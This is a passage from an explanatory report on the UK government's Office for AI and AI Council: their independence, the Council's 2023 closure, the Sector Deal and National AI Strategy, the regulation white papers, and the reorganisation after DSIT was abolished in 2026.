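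| Close tracking of diversity in AI | Continuing existing schemes, with no tracking mentioned |
| AI literacy for everyone, with an online academy | Accessible AI programmes for schools, with no academy mentioned |
| Easier access to data | A framework for government's role in making data available |
| Public scrutiny of automated decisions | An analysis of algorithmic transparency, with a view to a standard |
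| Support for AI start-ups | Studies of private funding and computing capacity |
| AI for defence and health | Separate strategies for each |

The Council had urged government to "double down" on its investment, but many of the actions were reviews, consultations or continuations of existing programmes. Some actions matched the Roadmap's recommendations but did not originate there. The Ministry of Defence, for example, had already announced its AI strategy in 2020.

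The Council's biggest success was probably persuading the government to produce a national AI strategy, although the House of Lords Liaison Committee had also asked for a five-year one only three weeks before the Roadmap came out. In the strategy, ministers said the Council had "played a central role in gathering evidence".

### Could the Council be independent?

The Council had no staff of its own, so the Office it advised served as its secretariat while members wrote the Roadmap, then published the finished report. A record note by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2022) describes the Council presenting the Roadmap to the Office, so the Office was also one of its main readers.

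The government also used the Council to spread its messages, though helping to promote a policy makes it harder to criticise. In September 2021 the Office asked members to tell their networks about the new law on screening company takeovers, and gave them a toolkit of key messages and graphics. The Council's terms of reference also asked it to raise the profile of the AI and Data Grand Challenge, which the Office oversaw.

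At their first meeting, the Council's members discussed how to support government while feeling "empowered to contribute independent, bold ideas". They sometimes acted on their own initiative, as with the Roadmap and their work on foundation models. These are AI systems, trained on very large amounts of data, that people can adapt to many tasks. They include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

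The Council sent ministers a memo on foundation models in December 2022, and a subgroup followed it with a longer briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, in April 2023. In it, Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues (2023) warned that Britain could fall behind, and find it increasingly hard to catch up, unless it acted to build national capability. They called the Council's advice "independent" and offered its networks to the government's new taskforce on the technology. The briefing was therefore also an argument for keeping the Council, which closed two months later.

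Dame Wendy Hall, who sat on the Council throughout, gave the fullest account by a member when she spoke to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in October 2023. She said that "with the Office for AI, we developed the 2021 strategy", and that the Council had also talked a lot to the Office about the white paper on regulation and helped to develop it (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She plainly thought of the Council as independent and did not accuse the Office of interfering, but the working partnership she described was close, and members who had helped to write a policy were not well placed to judge it.

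As secretariat, the Office wrote the AI Council's minutes, so it was recording what members thought of its own work. The minutes rarely identify which member held which view. In September 2022, members supported the government's approach to regulation, but asked for more clarity on measuring risk and said that regulators needed the right powers (AI Council, 2022). The minutes don't show how strongly anyone pressed these points.

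Members seem to have been free to reach their own conclusions, but the Council could not hold the Office to account. A separate secretariat, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute provided for the group on data stewardship law, would have given members more distance from officials but would not have restored the oversight role in the Sector Deal.

### The end of the Council

In its March 2023 white paper on regulation, the government said it would review the AI Council's role. The following month, the Council met, heard about the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million, and offered its support.

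The AI Council last met on 21 June 2023. Chloe Smith, the secretary of state at DSIT, thanked members for their help with the country's early approach to AI. Officials said the department wanted a "more flexible" arrangement, in which experts from across technology would advise on particular questions as they arose, and that it would invite Council members to join. Members asked that the new arrangement provide "critical challenge" and include people with different backgrounds and views. They spent the rest of the meeting advising on regulators and AI safety research.

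The UK government announced the closure on 7 July. It said that members' terms were ending, DSIT needed advice on a wider range of subjects, and the new group would complement the taskforce. In October the minister Paul Scully (2023) added in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that the change would "expand the diversity of input". He did not say whether any Council members were on the taskforce, which the written question had also asked.

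The wish for broader advice is a better explanation than the members' terms, especially as the Council dealt only with AI and DSIT covered science and technology as a whole. The point about terms is unconvincing because members who joined in 2019 had served more than three years, and the rules normally allowed them six. Two others had joined only in March 2021, and ministers could also have appointed new people.

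In June 2023 Tony Blair, the former prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a report that called for the AI Council's abolition. According to Carter's *UK Gov Establishing “Wider Group of Expertise” In Lieu of AI Council*, they complained that the government's advisers had missed the importance of large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They wanted ministers to prioritise advice from leading global technology companies.

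The criticism is partly fair. Members had noted in the Roadmap that recent progress came from much larger datasets, networks and computing power, but none of their 16 recommendations was about language models. They sent ministers a memo in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, which was fairly quick given that the government did not announce its taskforce until the following March. The proposed remedy also had a problem, because global technology companies have a large financial interest in how governments regulate AI.

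Hall complained that by October she no longer received regular updates on government policy. She was also unsure whether she was still the national champion for AI skills. She thought ministers were neglecting skills and other parts of the 2021 strategy because they were concentrating on the safety of the most advanced models. She wanted a new council, possibly with different members, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

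The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its advisory board that summer too, and the government again planned to consult a pool of experts. One former board member told The Record, a news site, that the board had kept minutes and worked transparently. The AI Council had also published minutes. The public would have no similar record of what individual advisers told the government about AI.

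## What did the Office produce, and what became of it in 2023?

### Delivering the Sector Deal

The Office carried out the Sector Deal mostly by getting other organisations to act. For example, in February 2019 the Office, UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute announced a £110 million skills package, according to the UK government's report on the Deal's first year. The package included 16 centres for doctoral training, where universities would train 1,000 new PhD students over five years. That averages 200 a year, the number of extra studentships promised in the Deal. But neither that report nor the government's 2021 account of the Deal's achievements gives the number of students who had started.

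The evidence is better for the conversion courses, which are master's degrees in AI and data science for graduates of other subjects. In June 2019 the prime minister announced 2,500 places, with up to 1,000 government scholarships. The Office for AI and the Office for Students funded the courses, and universities in England taught them. According to the government's National AI Strategy, more than 1,200 students enrolled in the first year. Over 40% were women, a quarter were Black, and 70% were on courses outside London and the South East. Only 22%, or roughly 270 students, had scholarships. The government later funded up to 2,000 more scholarships.

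The industry-funded master's degrees are harder to judge. The Deal promised a first cohort of 200 students. By May 2021 the UK government could name 18 companies that had paid for places or offered work placements, including Cisco and Welsh Water, but it didn't say how many students had benefited.

On data, the Office and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, worked with the Open Data Institute on three pilots of data trusts. The institute did the research, with different partners for each pilot:

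- **Wildlife:** Conservation charities shared images and sound recordings. The project trained algorithms that could help border officers identify illegal animal products with a smartphone, or alert rangers to gunshots.
- **Food waste:** The waste charity WRAP and large food companies looked at whether sharing data would help them track and measure the food they threw away.
- **Greenwich:** The London borough considered how shared data might improve public services.

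The institute published its findings in April 2019. It reported huge demand for data trusts, but the pilots covered only the first stages, scoping and design, so they could not show whether a working trust would persuade organisations to share more data. Still, the Deal had committed the government only to explore the idea, and the Office did that within a year.

The Office also produced guidance for public bodies. The consultancy Faculty, whose chief executive sat on the AI Council, helped to review where government could use AI. In July 2019 the government was still deciding what to do with the findings. After the review, the Office and the Government Digital Service published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* in 2019. They also worked with the Turing Institute on ethics and safety guidance, which described the harms AI systems could cause and ways to prevent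 them.

The guidelines on buying AI had a more direct effect. The Office wrote them with the World Economic Forum and tested a draft at a Forum event in Dalian, China. The Crown Commercial Service, which negotiates contracts for public bodies, then designed a purchasing system for AI to match the guidelines. Suppliers had to commit to bidding only for work whose ethical and technical requirements they could meet. The advice therefore became part of the terms on which companies sold to government, at least when buyers used the system. Local councils that had never heard of the guidelines, as a witness told the Lords in 2020, would have gained little from them.

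The government's 2019 and 2021 reports are little help in judging the Deal as a whole. Many entries in the second repeat the first almost word for word. The main additions were the finished procurement guidelines, more money for medical imaging centres and Britain's founding membership of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. In 2019 the government counted £50 million for the Derry and Strabane area as an achievement of the Deal, but in 2021 it counted only part of that sum. It also listed work by others, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute's guidance on explaining AI decisions. Neither report compares results with the measures of success that the Office was supposed to agree in 2018.

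### The National AI Strategy

BEIS, DCMS and the Office published the National AI Strategy together in September 2021. The ten-year plan contained 29 actions under three "pillars":

- **Investing in the long term:** The main commitment was a national research and innovation programme run by UKRI. The government also promised a study of the country's computing capacity.
- **Spreading AI across sectors and regions:** The Office and UKRI would start a programme for industries that had been slow to adopt AI.
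- **Governing AI:** The Office would prepare a white paper on regulation, and the government would pilot a hub to coordinate British work on international technical standards.

The Office was responsible for overall delivery of the strategy, including monitoring progress across government. This was a much larger job than delivering the Sector Deal, and the strategy contained no overall budget for it. The government cited £2.3 billion of public investment in AI, but that figure covered spending since 2014.

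Ministers also gave the Office a role in long-term safety. They said they took seriously the risk from an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking) whose aims conflicted with human ones. The Office was to coordinate departments' work on assessing such risks, starting by assessing how much technical expertise the government had.

A detailed and measurable plan was due by the end of 2021. The UK government published it on 18 July 2022 as the AI Action Plan, which reported on the strategy's first ten months. The table compares some of the strategy's commitments with that report and with dates from other government papers.

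| Commitment | Due | Position in July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for making data more available | Autumn 2021 | Published by DCMS |
| Roadmap for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems | By December 2021 | Published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in December 2021 |
| Analysis of algorithmic transparency in government | By September 2022 | Cabinet Office unit published a full standard in November 2021 |
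| Pilot of the AI Standards Hub | By September 2022 | Announced in January 2022, with the Turing Institute in the lead |
| Review of computing capacity | By September 2022 | Turing Institute had reviewed the evidence, and DCMS had begun a wider review |
| White paper on regulation | Early 2022 | Postponed to late 2022 |
| Strategy for AI in health and social care | Early 2022 | Not mentioned |
| Open collection of AI challenges for industry and society | By September 2022 | Not mentioned |
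| Cross-government work on long-term AI safety | No single date | Not mentioned |

Progress was therefore uneven. Several of the commitments met on time belonged to other organisations, while the white paper, the Office's biggest task, was late. Officials may have done confidential work on long-term safety that went unreported, but in 2023 ministers gave the subject to a new taskforce on advanced AI instead of building up the Office.

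Of the 46 items in the Action Plan, seven name the Office. Two concerned the conversion courses, and two were studies, one of how companies bring AI to market and one of how widely businesses would adopt it. The others were the Standards Hub, a £1 million investment in research on data justice, and a policy paper on regulation. Departments such as health, defence and the Treasury were responsible for much of the rest. This is roughly what one would expect of a coordinating team, but it makes the Office's influence hard to measure, because some departments would probably have gone ahead without it.

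The Action Plan's layout also made it "not straightforward" to match the outcomes with the strategy's actions, according to Tom Whittaker's *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The government had promised to publish numerical indicators regularly, but it was still developing them in July 2022. At that point the Office could list what departments had done but not show whether the strategy was working.

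### The plans for regulation

In 2018 the government agreed with the Lords that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. The medicines regulator, for example, would handle AI in medical devices. By 2021 ministers could see that regulators might contradict one another, or that each might assume a risk was somebody else's responsibility. In the strategy, the government asked the Office to test the existing policy against two main alternatives: removing rules that held back innovation, and adding principles for AI that applied in every sector.

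The Office's answer combined the existing policy with common principles. It appeared on the same day as the Action Plan, in DCMS's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). Nadine Dorries, the culture secretary, presented the paper to Parliament, and it carried only her department's name, although two departments owned the Office. The Office's officials probably did most of the drafting, since the government credited the Office with the paper in the Action Plan and asked people to send their comments to the Office.

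The paper described two features that make AI difficult to regulate, rather than setting a fixed legal definition as the European Union's proposed law did. The first was adaptiveness, which means that a system learns from data, so even its makers may struggle to explain a result. The second was autonomy, which means that a system can act without a person controlling each step, so it is harder to decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Regulators would work out more detailed definitions for their own fields.

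Regulators would also apply six principles. AI should be safe, technically secure, suitably transparent and fair. A legally identifiable person or company should be responsible for it, and people should be able to challenge its decisions. The principles would not be legally binding at first, and ministers wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter. DCMS gave the example of a start-up whose chatbot might offer legal, financial and medical advice. Several regulators could oversee such a company, and DCMS hoped they would issue guidance jointly or at least coordinate it.

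People had ten weeks to comment, until 26 September 2022. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded, and officials held detailed meetings with 39. The day after comments closed, Lizzie Greenhalgh told the AI Council about doubts over coordination and enforcement, and a concern that British rules should work alongside those of other countries.

The government gave a fuller account of the comments in the white paper that followed, DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Most respondents liked the idea of leaving the work to existing regulators. But some businesses described expensive and time-consuming confusion when it was unclear which regulator was responsible for an issue. Respondents suggested several remedies:

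- a larger role for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a voluntary group of four regulators
- a new coordinating body, such as a "Centre for AI Governance"
- a lead regulator for AI, chosen from the existing ones.

Others feared that nobody could enforce principles that were not in law, and a few wanted to know what would cause the government to legislate. Many firms expected to follow the strictest foreign rules anyway if they sold abroad, which would reduce the benefit of a lighter British system.

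Michelle Donelan, the first secretary of state at DSIT, published the white paper on 29 March 2023, about a year after its original deadline. She kept the basic design but merged the safety and security principles, leaving five in total. The government had proposed only a small coordinating layer in 2022, but it now planned central functions, including monitoring how well the system worked, assessing risks across the economy and helping companies to test new products. Government officials would carry these out at first, and after a year or more ministers would consider whether an independent body would do it better.

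The response on enforcement was weaker. The government expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which would oblige them to consider the principles but leave room for judgement. Even this would come only when Parliament had time, and not at all if monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. The government left the decision on what would trigger further action to a later consultation. There was a reasonable case for waiting because the technology was changing fast, but those who doubted the principles would have any effect still had no firm commitment to a law.

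### From a joint unit to part of a directorate

By the time of the white paper, the Office answered to one secretary of state instead of two. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had created DSIT on 7 February 2023, and Donelan had moved from DCMS to lead it. Disagreements that had once needed two Cabinet ministers could now go to her.

Little changed in public at first. The white paper invited comments until 21 June 2023 at the Office's old email address. The postal address, 100 Parliament Street, was the one DCMS had given the previous summer, with only the department's name changed. Officials were still using the Office's name in June 2023.

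The government dropped the Office's name in February 2024, a year after the merger. Donelan announced the change in a statement to Parliament that accompanied the government's response to the white paper consultation, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public sector technology. She said AI had become central to DSIT's wider work, so a separate brand no longer made sense. She also said the department was strengthening its recently established AI Policy Directorate and the AI Safety Institute.

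The government announced the change quietly. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation changed its name on the same day and had its own news story, the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, but the Office seems to have had only Donelan's statement and, by April 2024, a short notice on the UK government's website saying that it was now part of the AI Policy Directorate. It is unclear exactly when the Office's staff joined the directorate, but it was probably before the announcement, since the directorate already existed by then.

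The government remained interested in AI after the Office disappeared. By August 2025 DSIT had an interim director general for AI, Ollie Ilott, who was responsible for AI opportunities and the renamed AI Security Institute, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He was two grades above the deputy director who had run the Office.

### Where the work sits now

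DSIT itself lasted less than three and a half years. Andy Burnham's new government abolished it on 20 July 2026 and divided its work among three departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet published two days later, sets out the division:

- **The Cabinet Office** took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce serves the prime minister and Cabinet, with Sir Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, as its chair, according to the Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here*.
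- **The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST)**, a larger version of the business department, took over science and support for innovative companies.
- **DCMS** regained telecoms and online safety, and added the Government Digital Service.

Most of what the Office did therefore falls to the Cabinet Office and BIST. The main uncertainty is who handles regulation, which the government did not assign by name in the fact sheet. *The fall of DSIT*, a technology news report from Verdict, places AI regulation in BIST.

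Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST and attends Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). Two departments again share responsibility for AI, but one minister now serves in both, whereas in 2018 each department had its own.

Two weeks after the announcement, the Commons science committee complained to three secretaries of state that it still didn't know where DSIT's civil servants would go. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said thousands were affected, as reported in Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.
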